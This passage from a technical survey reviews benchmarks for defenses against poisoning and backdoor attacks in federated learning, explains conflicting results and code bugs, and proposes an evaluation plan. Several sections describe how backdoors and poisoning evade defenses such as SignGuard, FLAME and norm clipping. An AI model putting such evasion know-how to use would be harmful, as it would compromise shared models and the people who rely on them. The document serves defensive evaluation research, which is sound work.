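Krum was the most useful of the simple rules against A3FL, but its results depend heavily on the attack. On FEMNIST, it limited a fixed-patch backdoor to a 0.2% success rate, while an edge-case backdoor reached 96.5%. Edge-case backdoors use unusual but genuine-looking inputs, such as digits in a rare handwriting style, instead of an added mark. On CIFAR-10, an edge-case backdoor reached only 32.5% against Krum.

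The suite also includes Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make a backdoor last longer. Neurotoxin mainly changes parameters that honest clients rarely update. Both attacks worked better when all malicious clients trained on the same dataset. With different datasets, each attacker picks different parameters, so together the attackers are more likely to change some that honest training soon overwrites. A test that gives every attacker the same data may therefore overstate how long a backdoor survives.

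The 2026 ICLR version of *BackFed* makes more cautious claims about how widely these failures apply. It concludes that several popular methods perform poorly under standardized settings, and that some defenses greatly reduce accuracy or take too long to combine updates. It gives equal weight to the weaknesses of the attacks, most of which need so much extra training time that a server with a deadline might never receive their updates. The detailed figures above come from the 2025 version.

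### Ideal and practical conditions in TFLlib

TFLlib runs the same attack in an ideal and a practical setting to address the gap between laboratory attacks and attacks on working systems. Several backdoors that nearly always succeeded in the ideal setting became unreliable in the practical one.

Because the server used the plain mean, these results measure how dangerous the attacks are, not how well any defense works. Chen and colleagues also define measures for untargeted attacks but leave the results out of the paper. Researchers evaluating a defense could still use TFLlib to check whether an attack that looks strong under ideal conditions is a threat in practice.

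### What the suites leave out

**Adaptive attacks.** An adaptive attack is tailored to one defense, but a suite runs the same attacks against every defense. In the Blades code repository, Li and colleagues list only one attack as adaptive, the distance-maximizing attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. If this is Min-Max, as the Blades paper suggests, it doesn't use knowledge of the defense. FLPoison describes the version of the Fang attack that simulates Krum, which is adaptive against Krum but standard against most of the other defenses.

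Li and colleagues wrote one attack by hand, tailored to the defense SignGuard. SignGuard had stopped the ALIE and Min-Max attacks because both gave updates an unusual mix of positive and negative values. Li and colleagues reversed half of the signs in a way that kept the normal mix, and the attacks got through. In a standard run of the suite, SignGuard would have appeared safe against both.

Fenaux and colleagues tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and a Dirichlet partition at α = 0.5, which appears to be the same federation as FLPoison's. With four malicious clients, their tailored backdoor had an ASR above 50%. In the closest FLPoison setting, the average ASR against FLAME was 20.3%. Part of the gap exists because the first figure comes from a single strong attack and the second is an average that includes weak ones. The tailored attacker also sees every honest update. Even so, readers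 can't tell from FLPoison's average that such an attack exists.

None of the comparisons above gives every method the same number of tuning trials. FLPoison mostly keeps the settings from the original papers, which left ALIE weak on CIFAR-10 and made FoolsGold crash there. But Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for some defenses that trained slowly on unequal data. This was sensible, but it gave those defenses help that others didn't get. A suite could remove this difference by allowing each method, for example, 20 trial runs and publishing all of them.

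A suite's builders may also favor their own defense. Han and colleagues concluded from their tests that nearly all existing defenses are impractical because they lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. They argue that a defense should activate only after it detects an attack. They then developed a defense based on these findings, and FedSecurity includes it. Their argument has merit, since attacks are probably rare, but a comparison by researchers with no defense of their own would be stronger evidence.

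The benchmark suites' software can handle many clients. Blades, for example, can assign several clients to one process and train them in turn, so the number of processors doesn't limit the number of clients. But most published results come from federations of 20 to 100 clients. A single compromised client makes up 1.7% of a 60-client federation and 5% of a 20-client one. *Back to the Drawing Board* puts the realistic limit on the share of compromised clients at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, so these federations are too small to represent it. Blades and FLPoison also have all clients take part in every round, which makes their results more relevant to a group of hospitals than to a network of phones.

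A fixed list of attacks goes out of date. The newest attack in Blades dates from 2021 and the newest in FLPoison from 2022. FLPoison therefore lacks optimized-trigger attacks such as A3FL and IBA, and including them might make its averages for FLAME and Krum much worse. Adding an attack changes every average in the table, so later papers need to state which version of the suite they used. ByzFL's release number, 0.0.11, suggests that the software is still changing.

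### Suites and the papers that could use them

These suites have not always built on one another. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues described FLPoison as, to their knowledge, the first large-scale unified benchmark for poisoning defenses. Their paper doesn't cite Blades or FedSecurity, which had been public for years and cover many of the same attacks and aggregation rules.

New suites have also appeared for special kinds of federation. *BackDFL* (2026) covers decentralized federated learning, in which clients exchange models with one another without a central server. It is a separate framework from *BackFed*, but both include the attacks DBA, Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA and the defenses Multi-Krum, FLAME and DeepSight. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu et al.) tests backdoors in networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules or social networks. It varies 13 factors on 13 datasets, with 1,725 configurations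 and more than 8,000 tests.

Three recent defense papers offer little evidence that any suite has become a common standard. Wang and colleagues (2026) divided MNIST among 20 clients by sorting part of it by label, while FLPoison uses 50 clients and a Dirichlet partition. Mitra and colleagues (2026) built their own federation of four aircraft operators. Fenaux and colleagues (2025) used a setup close to one of FLPoison's, but with attacks that the suite doesn't include. Three papers are too few to measure adoption, and any of them may have borrowed code from a suite. Even so, readers can't directly compare their results with a suite's tables, because the clients, data splits or attacks differ.

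## Why published results contradict one another

Results about defenses still conflict, even when they come from shared benchmarks. FLPoison ranks FLAME among the best defenses against backdoors, but in BackFed a simple backdoor succeeded more often against FLAME than against the plain mean. Researchers have also disagreed since 2019 about whether norm clipping stops backdoors. Differences in experimental setup explain much of the conflict, and coding errors may explain some of the rest.

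### Random noise as a weak test and a strong attack

Khan and colleagues count Gaussian noise and sign flipping among the naive attacks that prove little about a defense. They base this view on earlier papers, since their own experiments use the Fang attack, Dyn-Opt and an adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues tested noise and sign flipping against 17 defenses and concluded that these two and the Fang attack are the most effective of eight untargeted attacks.

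That conclusion is based on averages, which the table below splits by dataset and by how the clients' data was divided. Each figure is the model's accuracy averaged over the defenses and two training algorithms, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 62% | 72% | 53% | 48% |
| Sign flipping | 66% | 49% | 58% | 51% |
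| Fang attack | 72% | 50% | 59% | 42% |
| ALIE | 71% | 44% | 75% | 66% |
| Min-Sum | 89% | 25% | 70% | 61% |

With IID data, noise was the strongest of the eight attacks on both datasets. With non-IID data on MNIST, noise was the second weakest, and Min-Sum, which had hardly worked on IID data, was the strongest. Zhang and colleagues write both that the two simple attacks do especially well on heterogeneous data and that they work better on IID data.

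Averaging over defenses also makes crude attacks look stronger than subtle ones. Suppose a noise attack cuts accuracy to 10% under four of ten defenses and leaves it at 95% under the other six, for an average of 61%. A subtler attack that lowers accuracy to 75% under all ten looks weaker on average, but it is the only one of the two that harms an operator who has chosen one of the six defenses that withstand noise. Zhang and colleagues describe a pattern of this kind, in which Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the geometric median handle noise and sign flipping well, while simple outlier detectors do not.

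The two papers also use different kinds of noise. One of the papers that Khan and colleagues cite used the mild version that imitates honest updates, while Zhang and colleagues draw random numbers centered on zero, with a variance the experimenter chooses. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ adds noise of about $0.1\sigma$ to every parameter of a plain average in every round. That would swamp most networks at $\sigma = 1$ but hardly matter at $\sigma = 0.001$. Zhang and colleagues give the value only in their code's configuration files.

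Results also depend on the proportion of clients that are malicious. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 10% to 48% on MNIST, accuracy fell by 15% under noise, 31% under the Fang attack and 35% under sign flipping. Their main MNIST results use 48%, a level at which Krum and several other rules have no guarantee.

Both papers can therefore be right. Noise can destroy a poor defense, so failing the test is informative, but passing it is only weak evidence of a good defense, because many old rules also pass.

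### FLAME in two benchmarks

In FLPoison, backdoors and other data-poisoning attacks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 22.2% against FLAME on MNIST. In BackFed, a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch of pixels had an ASR of 84.2% against FLAME on CIFAR-10, and FLAME flagged only 11.5% of malicious updates. The difference in dataset does not seem to explain the gap, because FLPoison also tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 and found an even lower average ASR of 17.9%.

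| Setting | FLPoison, CIFAR-10 | *BackFed*, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Split of the data | IID and Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 |
| Clients | 20, all in every round | 100, with 10 per round |
| Malicious clients | 4 in every round | 10 in total, so one per round on average |
| Poisoned examples | 20 of every 64 | 20 of every 64 |
| Model when the attack starts | Apparently untrained | Trained for 2,000 rounds, then 300 more with FLAME |
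| Server's learning rate | 1 | 0.1 |
| ASR reported | Average over seven attacks | One attack, averaged over its last 30 rounds |

The model and the share of poisoned examples are the same, so neither explains the gap. The data split doesn't explain it either, because FLAME's average attack success rate (ASR) was 20.3% in the closest FLPoison setting, which used non-IID data and several local passes. More malicious clients should raise the ASR, but FLPoison has more of them per round and a lower ASR.

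The last row of the table could account for a large part of the gap. Seven attacks that average 20.3% add up to about 142 points, so if the fixed patch alone had reached 84.2%, the other six would only need to average about 10%. Two of those six, label flipping and alternating minimization, were weak in this setting, averaging 4.7% and 1.7% across all defenses. The fixed patch could therefore beat FLAME most of the time and still be consistent with FLPoison's average. The ASR of that one attack against FLAME would show whether the two benchmarks disagree at all.

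Round size may also explain some of the disagreement. FLAME looks for a cluster containing more than half of the updates in a round, which means at least 6 of 10 in *BackFed* and 11 of 20 in FLPoison. A few unusual honest clients can break up a cluster of 6 more easily than a cluster of 11. In *BackFed*'s test on FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round, FLAME caught 69.4% of the malicious updates from a fixed-patch attack. But its precision was only 13.5%, so it must have flagged roughly half of all clients.

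On CIFAR-10, FLAME caught fewer malicious clients than removing the same number at random would have. Either the malicious updates lay closer to the majority, or the software has a fault. *BackFed* itself lists FLAME's clustering step as a place where poor tuning or numerical instability could make honest updates look malicious. A small test could rule out a gross error by giving the code nine nearly parallel updates and one that points the opposite way, then checking that it discards the odd one.

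### Norm clipping since 2019

Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that norm clipping largely prevented backdoors. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*.

The two papers tested different backdoors. Sun and colleagues had attackers relabel some writers' 7s as 1s, with at most one malicious client per round on average. *Attack of the Tails* introduced edge-case backdoors. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, one version adds digits from ARDIS, a collection of historical Swedish handwriting, to ordinary MNIST digits. Few honest clients hold such examples, so their training does little to correct the wrong answers. The attacker also uses projected gradient descent to keep the update under the clipping threshold while preserving most of its effect. A second version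 also scales up the update before sending it.

The attack schedule also changed. According to *BackFed*, *Attack of the Tails* had an attacker take part at fixed intervals. Clipping limits how far one client can move the model in a single round, but these movements can add up over many rounds. With a clipping threshold of $M$ and ten clients per round, one malicious update moves a plain average by at most $M/10$. If one malicious client takes part in each of 300 rounds and always pushes in the same direction, it can move the model by up to $30M$ in total, minus whatever honest training undoes.

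The later results in *BackFed* fit this explanation. The table shows the ASR with and without norm clipping.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain mean | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, plain mean | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, one scaled-up round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed patch, many rounds | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Edge-case inputs, many rounds | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
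| Split-up trigger, many rounds | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Clipping completely stopped the attack that used a single large update, but it had almost no effect on the edge-case backdoor. The fixed-patch backdoor also survived clipping when the attackers had many rounds, so a backdoor does not need rare inputs to succeed. In FLPoison, clipping also made little difference on average. Compared with the plain mean, norm clipping lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 76.7% to 75.6% on MNIST and from 57.9% to 54.5% on CIFAR-10.

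The 2019 result may well be correct for the setting that Sun and colleagues tested, which was handwritten digits with one attacker per round and the clipping threshold they chose. But later papers should not cite it as evidence that clipping stops backdoors in general. The evidence from *BackFed* supports a narrower claim, that clipping defeats attacks that depend on a few very large updates.

### Minor and serious threats from the same kind of attack

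*Back to the Drawing Board* and the Stack Overflow test by Khan and colleagues both suggest that untargeted poisoning is a small problem for large federations. PoisonedFL, an untargeted attack published in 2025, suggests the opposite, because its attacker gets past recent defenses without knowing anything about the honest clients' updates.

These results depend more on how many clients the attacker controls, and whether its updates push in the same direction from round to round, than on how much it knows. The attacker in Khan and colleagues' experiments normally sees every honest update, yet it had no effect on the Stack Overflow model when it controlled under 2% of the clients. PoisonedFL's attacker sees far less and succeeds, so knowledge can't explain why the results differ.

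A rough calculation shows how these two combine. Suppose the server selects 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, as in the Stack Overflow test, and averages their updates with equal weight. Suppose also that each malicious update is no longer than an honest one, and that all malicious clients in a round push the model in the same direction. The table shows their total push over all of training, in units of one honest update's length.

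| Malicious share | Same direction in every round | New random direction each round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 8 |
| 2% | 30 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A consistent attacker with 2% of the clients pushes the model further than an inconsistent one with 20%. The Fang attack falls somewhere between the two because it recalculates its direction from the honest updates every round. The 2% threshold that Khan and colleagues measured with it may therefore not hold for PoisonedFL.

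At 0.01%, however, even perfect consistency moves the model by less than one honest update over all of training. The real effect would normally be even smaller, since honest clients keep pulling the model back. This supports the optimistic view for federations that verify their devices and limit the length of updates.

The dispute then depends on whether an attacker can control a few percent of the clients, which is mostly a matter of how easily it can register fake ones. Running PoisonedFL with the attacker controlling 0.1% and 0.01% of the clients, in a federation of hundreds of thousands, would directly test the optimistic side's position. Neither side's usual experiments cover that case.

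### Errors in released code

Researchers often test a defense by downloading an attack's official code, so a mistake there can spread to many papers. The code review in *BackFed* found problems in several attacks:

- **Triggers added too late.** Most of the attacks add the trigger after the software has transformed the image, for example by normalizing its pixel values.
- **Impossible pixels in A3FL.** The code lets poisoned inputs take values from −2 to 2, although *BackFed* gives the valid range as 0 to 1.
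- **A faulty opponent for 3DFed.** 3DFed is a backdoor attack designed to slip past detectors. Its code miscalculates the distances between clusters in DeepSight, which makes that defense much worse at finding malicious updates.
- **Shared data in Neurotoxin.** The same poisoned dataset serves for training and for testing.

Adding triggers after normalization matters because a real attacker controls the picture, not the processing that follows. Common normalization for CIFAR-10 subtracts about 0.49 from each pixel value and divides the result by about 0.25, so a white pixel, with a value of 1, becomes about 2. If the attack code writes a 1 into the normalized image, it draws a light gray pixel with an original value of about 0.74. If the test code adds the trigger the same way, the experiment reports a high attack success rate for a trigger that differs from the white patch the paper describes.

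The complaint about A3FL also depends on how the pixels are normalized. After this kind of normalization, valid pixels run from about −2 to 2, which is the range A3FL allows. That range includes impossible values only if the code scales pixels to between 0 and 1 without normalizing them further. *BackFed* calls the 0-to-1 values "normalized", so the two teams may have used the word differently. If the pixels stay between 0 and 1, the bug lets the attacker use a trigger brighter than white, which no real image could contain.

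When training and test data overlap, a model can memorize the poisoned examples it has seen, so the resulting ASR is a poor measure of how well the backdoor works on new inputs. Because of the error in 3DFed's code, its attack was tested against a broken version of DeepSight, and the result doesn't show that the attack can beat a correct implementation.

*BackFed* reports that A3FL became significantly less effective after the correction, but gives no figures for before and after. The attack was still effective in the benchmark's own tests, reaching 96.9% against the plain mean on CIFAR-10. Without before-and-after figures for each correction, readers can't tell which published rankings would change.

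When an attack's strength is overstated, the defenses tested against it look too weak. A faulty reimplementation of an older defense makes a new one look better by comparison. Benchmarks can contain such errors too, and *BackFed* warns that a misplaced trigger or a badly trained trigger generator could distort its own results.

### Failed reproductions and text that doesn't match the tables

When Khan and colleagues tried to reproduce FedRecover on Fashion-MNIST, they could not reach the published accuracy with the published learning rate of 0.0003, so they used 0.003. On a simple problem where 2,000 rounds at the higher rate remove 95% of the initial error, the lower rate would remove only 26% in the same number of rounds. The published rate may be a misprint, or the two programs may differ in some other way, such as whether they sum or average the loss over a batch.

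With the new learning rate, Khan and colleagues considered their results consistent with the original ones. On MNIST, where they kept a separate learning rate, the Fang attack reduced accuracy by 15 points in the FedRecover paper and by 12 in their own run. These results are close enough to confirm that the attack works, but they differ too much to settle a dispute over two or three points.

A reproduction should begin with the original setup. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on FEMNIST without doing this first, so the cause of its failure there remains unknown.

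Some contradictions start within a single paper. *BackFed* says in its text that Multi-Krum drove the edge-case backdoor below 20% on CIFAR-10, but its table gives 35.4%. The text also says that the optimized-trigger attacks A3FL and IBA made all the detectors near-random or ineffective. In the table, Multi-Krum still caught 84.5% of A3FL's malicious updates and 81.8% of IBA's, yet the backdoors succeeded 60.5% and 100% of the time. Apparently, either the remaining updates were enough to implant the backdoors, or the triggers partly worked without any poisoning. A later paper that quotes only the text would report that Multi-Krum failed to detect the malicious updates, when it caught most of them but did not stop the backdoors.

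### Changing one factor at a time

The natural way to explain why two papers disagree is to start from one paper's setup and change one factor at a time until the result matches the other's. *BackFed* did this for the distributed backdoor attack. When it restored the original schedule for the malicious clients, the attack became stronger, which is good evidence that the schedule caused at least part of the disagreement.

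The method works well when each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. FLPoison's grid allows a check, because it crosses two training algorithms with two ways of splitting the data. These are the average accuracies from Zhang and colleagues on MNIST under two attacks:

| Attack | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% | 91.4% | 35.2% |
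| ALIE | 88.7% | 31.6% | 53.1% | 56.8% |

For Min-Max, changing only the split lowers the result by 59.6 points, and changing only the algorithm raises it by 4.2 points. Adding these two effects gives a predicted 31.8% for the last column, close to the actual 35.2%.

The same calculation fails for ALIE. Changing the split alone lowers accuracy by 57.1 points and changing the algorithm alone lowers it by 35.6, so changing both should give an accuracy of −4%, but the actual figure is 56.8%. Non-IID data made ALIE far more damaging under FedSGD but slightly less damaging under FedOpt, so a researcher who tested only one algorithm would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

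The size of such an interaction is

$$I = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

where $y_{00}$ is the result in the starting setup, $y_{10}$ and $y_{01}$ are the results with one factor changed, and $y_{11}$ is the result with both changed. It comes to 3.4 points for Min-Max and 60.8 for ALIE.

Testing every combination of $k$ factors takes $2^k$ setups, a number that grows quickly. Researchers can run fewer by starting from each paper's setup in turn and switching one factor at a time to the other paper's value. That takes $2k+2$ setups, or 14 instead of 64 for six factors. If a factor has about the same effect from both starting points, it probably doesn't interact much with the others. If the effects differ, researchers can test every combination of the few factors involved.

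For FLAME, the easiest step is to report FLPoison's fixed-patch result separately. Running identical settings in both code bases would then show any difference caused by the software. If a gap remains, the possible causes are the number of clients per round, the malicious share, the starting model and the server's learning rate. Testing two values of each would take 16 combinations, or 80 runs with five seeds per combination.

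However, some of these factors can't be changed alone. Going from 20 clients to 100 gives FLAME more updates to cluster if all clients take part, but it also cuts each client's share of CIFAR-10 from 2,500 training images to 500. Lowering the server's learning rate slows training, so the model is at an earlier stage after the same number of rounds. The experimenter has to decide what to hold fixed, such as the images per client or the accuracy at which the attack starts, and this choice could change the result.

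Random variation also limits the method. If a single run has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation is about 7 points for the difference between two runs and 10 for an interaction calculated from four. Averaging over five seeds per setup reduces these to about 3 and 4.5 points. That is precise enough to investigate FLAME's 60-point gap, but not to explain a 3-point difference between two papers.

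## A worked evaluation plan for one defense

Consider a hypothetical defense that limits the length of each update and gives more weight to updates that agree with a reference. In each round, the server computes the reference update $g_0$ from a small clean dataset and combines the clients' updates $\Delta_k$ as

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k \,\min(1,\, M/\lVert\Delta_k\rVert)\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}, \qquad s_k=\max(0,\cos(\Delta_k,g_0))$$

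where $M$ is the norm limit. If $M$ equals the length of $g_0$, this is a variant of FLTrust that Cao and colleagues tested under the name FLTrust-ParNorm. FLTrust itself also stretches short updates to that length. On MNIST, the variant's error was 6% with and without attacks, and FLTrust's was 5% or 6%, so rounding alone could explain the gap. A paper that proposed the hypothetical defense would need a harder test.

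### The claim and the threat model

A paper could state both in one paragraph:

The tests check three claims: under attack, the defense keeps accuracy within 5 points of the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack; it keeps a backdoor's success rate within 10 points of the same trigger's rate on an unpoisoned model; and without an attack, it lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. The defense is intended for a federation of thousands of phones. The server selects clients at random, can read each client's update and holds 500 clean examples from paid volunteers. The attacker wants to lower overall accuracy or plant a backdoor. They control 1%, 10% or 20% of all clients and can coordinate them and change their data, training and updates, but cannot choose when the server selects them. They know the global model, the aggregation rule and the norm limit, but not the honest clients' updates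 or the server's examples. Further tests repeat the most damaging attacks with an attacker who knows both.

The experimenter should fix these numbers before the first run, because a limit chosen afterward can always be one that the defense meets.

The defense can work only if the server holds clean data and sees individual updates. *BackFed* rules out clean data on the server in its threat model. Four of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, so an operator who turns it on can't use this defense.

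### Six rules to compare

The plan compares six aggregation rules. The first is the plain mean, which shows whether an attack works and how much the defense reduces accuracy. Its training settings should be well tuned, since good settings alone can weaken a backdoor. The second is FLTrust, the closest published competitor. The next three each remove one part of the defense. One uses clipping without the similarity weights, one uses the weights without clipping, and one keeps both but removes the weights' floor at zero, so that updates opposed to the reference get negative weights. The sixth is the full defense.

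Each part of the defense needs to be tested against the attack it is supposed to stop. When Cao and colleagues removed length normalization from FLTrust, its error on MNIST was 6% under label flipping, compared with 5% for the full method, but 94% under a scaled backdoor attack. Testing only against label flipping would have made normalization look almost useless. Removing the floor at zero raised the error to 28% even without an attacker.

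The paper should also report the error of a model trained only on the server's clean examples. In Cao and colleagues' test, a model trained on 100 such examples had an error of 21%, so the clients' data clearly helped. If this model did nearly as well as the federated one, the operator would have little reason to accept updates from strangers. This check needs no attacks, so five seeds on three datasets add only 15 runs.

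### Datasets, splits and malicious fractions

CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 10 per round, allows comparison with earlier work and is hard enough for attacks to have a visible effect. FEMNIST is closest to the intended deployment, with 3,550 writers and 30 per round in *BackFed*'s version. Reddit comments, with 83,293 users and 100 per round, add a next-word prediction task because few defense papers test on text. *BackFed* also includes Sentiment140, which has tweets from 660,120 users but only about 2.4 per user. An update trained on two or three tweets has a very noisy direction, so this defense would weight clients largely by chance.

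Each dataset has a mild split and a hard split. For CIFAR-10, these are Dirichlet partitions at α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. For FEMNIST and Reddit, the hard split keeps each person's data together. The mild split shuffles the examples among clients without changing how many each client holds, so any difference in results comes from which client holds which examples.

The fractions of malicious clients are 1%, 10% and 20%. Even 1% is high for an attacker who has to break into real phones, but it is the smallest nonzero fraction possible in a federation of 100 clients. *BackFed* uses 10%. Many defense papers use 20%, which is plausible if an attacker can register fake clients.

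### Eight standard attacks

| Attack | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Label flipping | Needs no access to the training software |
| ALIE | Hides within the normal spread of honest updates |
| Inner product manipulation | Points away from the honest mean, so the floor at zero should stop it |
| Fang attack, trimmed-mean version | Common in earlier tests, including FLTrust's |
| Min-Max | Searches for its own strength in every round |
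| Scaled backdoor, one round | Clipping should stop it |
| Unscaled backdoor, many rounds | Got past plain clipping in *BackFed* |
| Optimized trigger (A3FL) | Beat most defenses in *BackFed* |

A3FL optimizes pixels, so the Reddit tests replace it with an edge-case backdoor that uses rare but natural phrases. For ALIE, inner product manipulation, the Fang attack and Min-Max, the attacker estimates the honest updates from the malicious clients' own data.

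### Spending 4,320 runs

Testing every combination with five seeds would take

$$8 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 6 \times 5 = 4{,}320$$

runs, for 8 attacks, 3 datasets, 2 splits, 3 malicious fractions, 6 rules and 5 seeds. At two GPU-hours per run, that is 90 days on four GPUs. Each additional rule adds 720 runs, and trying every attack at three strengths triples the total to 12,960. The grid also leaves out attack-free runs and adaptive attacks.

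Much of that effort would go to attacks that a rule stops easily. A better plan is to screen all the attacks briefly and use the saved runs for the dangerous ones. Here a "setting" is one of the six combinations of dataset and split.

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| No attack: 6 rules, 6 settings, 6 seeds | 216 |
| Screening: 8 attacks at 3 strengths, 6 rules, 6 settings, 20% malicious, 1 seed | 864 |
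| Worst untargeted attack and worst backdoor for each rule and setting: 3 fractions, 6 new seeds | 1,296 |
| Developing the adaptive attacks | 1,296 |
| Final adaptive attacks, untargeted and backdoor: full defense and FLTrust, 6 settings, 3 fractions, 6 seeds | 432 |
| Main comparison: full defense and FLTrust on FEMNIST split by writer, 3 fractions, 36 seeds | 216 |
| **Total** | **4,320** |

The total is the same, but 40% of the runs now go to adaptive attacks.

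The screening stage uses fewer seeds and malicious fractions to save runs, but it still tests every attack on every rule and setting. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that changing one factor at a time can't reveal interactions, such as the one between data split and training algorithm under ALIE in FLPoison.

Screening with one seed will sometimes pick the wrong attack. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and one attack is truly 5 points worse than another, a single run of each ranks them wrongly 12% of the time. Attacks that come within a few points of the worst should therefore advance too, with the extra runs taken from the development budget. The screening also assumes that the worst attacks at 20% malicious clients are also the worst at 1%. Repeating the screening at 1% for the full defense alone would take 144 runs.

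The adaptive attacker searches for harmful updates that stay within length $M$ and point close enough to the reference direction to keep a high weight. The development runs should repeat this attack with each part of the defense switched off in turn.

The evaluation should also test biased clean data on the server, and do so under attack, because accuracy without an attack can hide the problem. When Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the server's examples from one class, the bias raised the error from 18% to 21% without an attack and from 20% to 68% under their adaptive attack.

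Choosing faster software can also shorten the evaluation. *BackFed* reports that its software, using four GPUs, ran more than seven times as fast as FLPoison on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients per round.

### How many seeds

To compare two defenses, the number of runs needed for each is

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$.

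| Spread $\sigma$ | Difference $\delta$ | Runs per defense |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5 points | 6 |
| 3 points | 2 points | 36 |
| 10 points | 2 points | 392 |

This is why the plan uses 6 seeds for most comparisons and 36 for the main one. The formula assumes $\sigma$ is known. When $\sigma$ is estimated from only six runs per defense, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is closer to 75%, and a seventh run restores it to about 80%. The last row shows that small differences are impractical to detect when some runs fail and others succeed.

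A small pilot study can give a misleading $\sigma$. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show that five pilot runs can easily underestimate $\sigma$ by enough that a researcher would plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more final runs than the formula gives. They also compared a reinforcement-learning algorithm with itself, using five seeds per group, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

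The $n$ in the formula is the number of training runs, not test images. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error for an accuracy of 80% is only 0.4 points, but this doesn't measure how much another training run would differ. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that data sampling, starting parameters and the choice of training settings all markedly affect results. Each seed in the plan should therefore change the starting parameters, the selected clients, the malicious clients, the server's clean examples and any artificial split.

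Using the same seeds for both defenses can reduce the number of runs. Krishnamachari gives the formula for paired runs:

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If the two defenses' results have a correlation of 0.5, $s$ equals $\sigma$, and a 2-point difference needs 18 pairs instead of 36 runs per defense. For pairing to work, the software should generate the federation and the order of client selection once per seed and replay them for each defense. Giving both programs the same seed isn't enough, because a defense that draws extra random numbers changes every later draw.

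Krishnamachari generally prefers bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the observed runs, but recommends t-distribution intervals for fewer than about eight runs. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap below 20 runs because it produced false alarms about 10% of the time in their small samples, instead of 5%. Both recommendations support using the t-distribution for the plan's six-seed comparisons.

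### When the worst of many results is selected

The lowest accuracy in a large table is partly due to chance. The screening runs each rule against five untargeted attacks at three strengths, or 15 runs per setting. If all 15 attacks were equally harmful and the results had a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest would be about 5 points below the true accuracy on average. A defense tested against more attacks, or one with noisier results, would look worse for that reason alone.

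The plan's third stage therefore repeats the selected attack with new seeds. The paper should report only the new runs as the worst-case result, because averaging in the screening run would bring back part of the bias.

The bias also returns if the paper reports the lowest result among the six settings after the third stage. Each result is then an average over six seeds, so if all six settings were equally hard, the lowest average would be about 1.6 points too low. The main comparison avoids this by fixing its setting, FEMNIST split by writer, before there are any results. It still needs new seeds if earlier results determine which attack it uses.

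Significance tests need a separate correction. If a researcher compares two equally good defenses under eight attacks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34% for independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by eight. This raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 2.73, so the 6 runs become 10 and the 36 become 58.

The correction is necessary for claiming that the defense is better under at least one of the eight attacks, but not for claiming that it is better under all eight, because the second claim already requires every test to be significant at the 5% level.

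The 2-point limit on lost accuracy needs a different test, because a nonsignificant difference from the plain mean doesn't prove that the loss is small. The whole 95% confidence interval for the loss should lie below 2 points.

### What to publish

Krishnamachari's minimum for a reproducible paper includes the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, the code and the tuning procedure, which should be the same for the baselines. A test of a poisoning defense should publish more, because readers also have to judge how hard the attacker tried:

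- the threat model, the three claims and the screening rule, with evidence that they predate the results
- every setting of the training, the data split, the defenses and the attacks, including how the server got its clean examples
- the number of tuning trials for each defense and each attack, and the data used to choose the settings
- the adaptive attacks that failed, with their objectives, search steps and results with the defense off
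- the code for attacks and defenses, with a run that reproduces a published result
- the accuracy and attack success rate in every round of every run, including the screening runs

Published code lets others find bugs like those in the attack code that *BackFed* reviewed. If each of the 4,320 runs lasts 1,000 rounds and records four numbers per round, the raw results take up only about 70 MB.

The paper should also report how many runs it excluded and why it excluded each one. Krishnamachari advises writing the exclusion rule before seeing any results and never excluding a run because of its outcome. A run that stops because of a power failure can be repeated with the same seed. If the model's parameters grow without limit under attack and the program crashes, the defense has failed, and the run belongs in the results.
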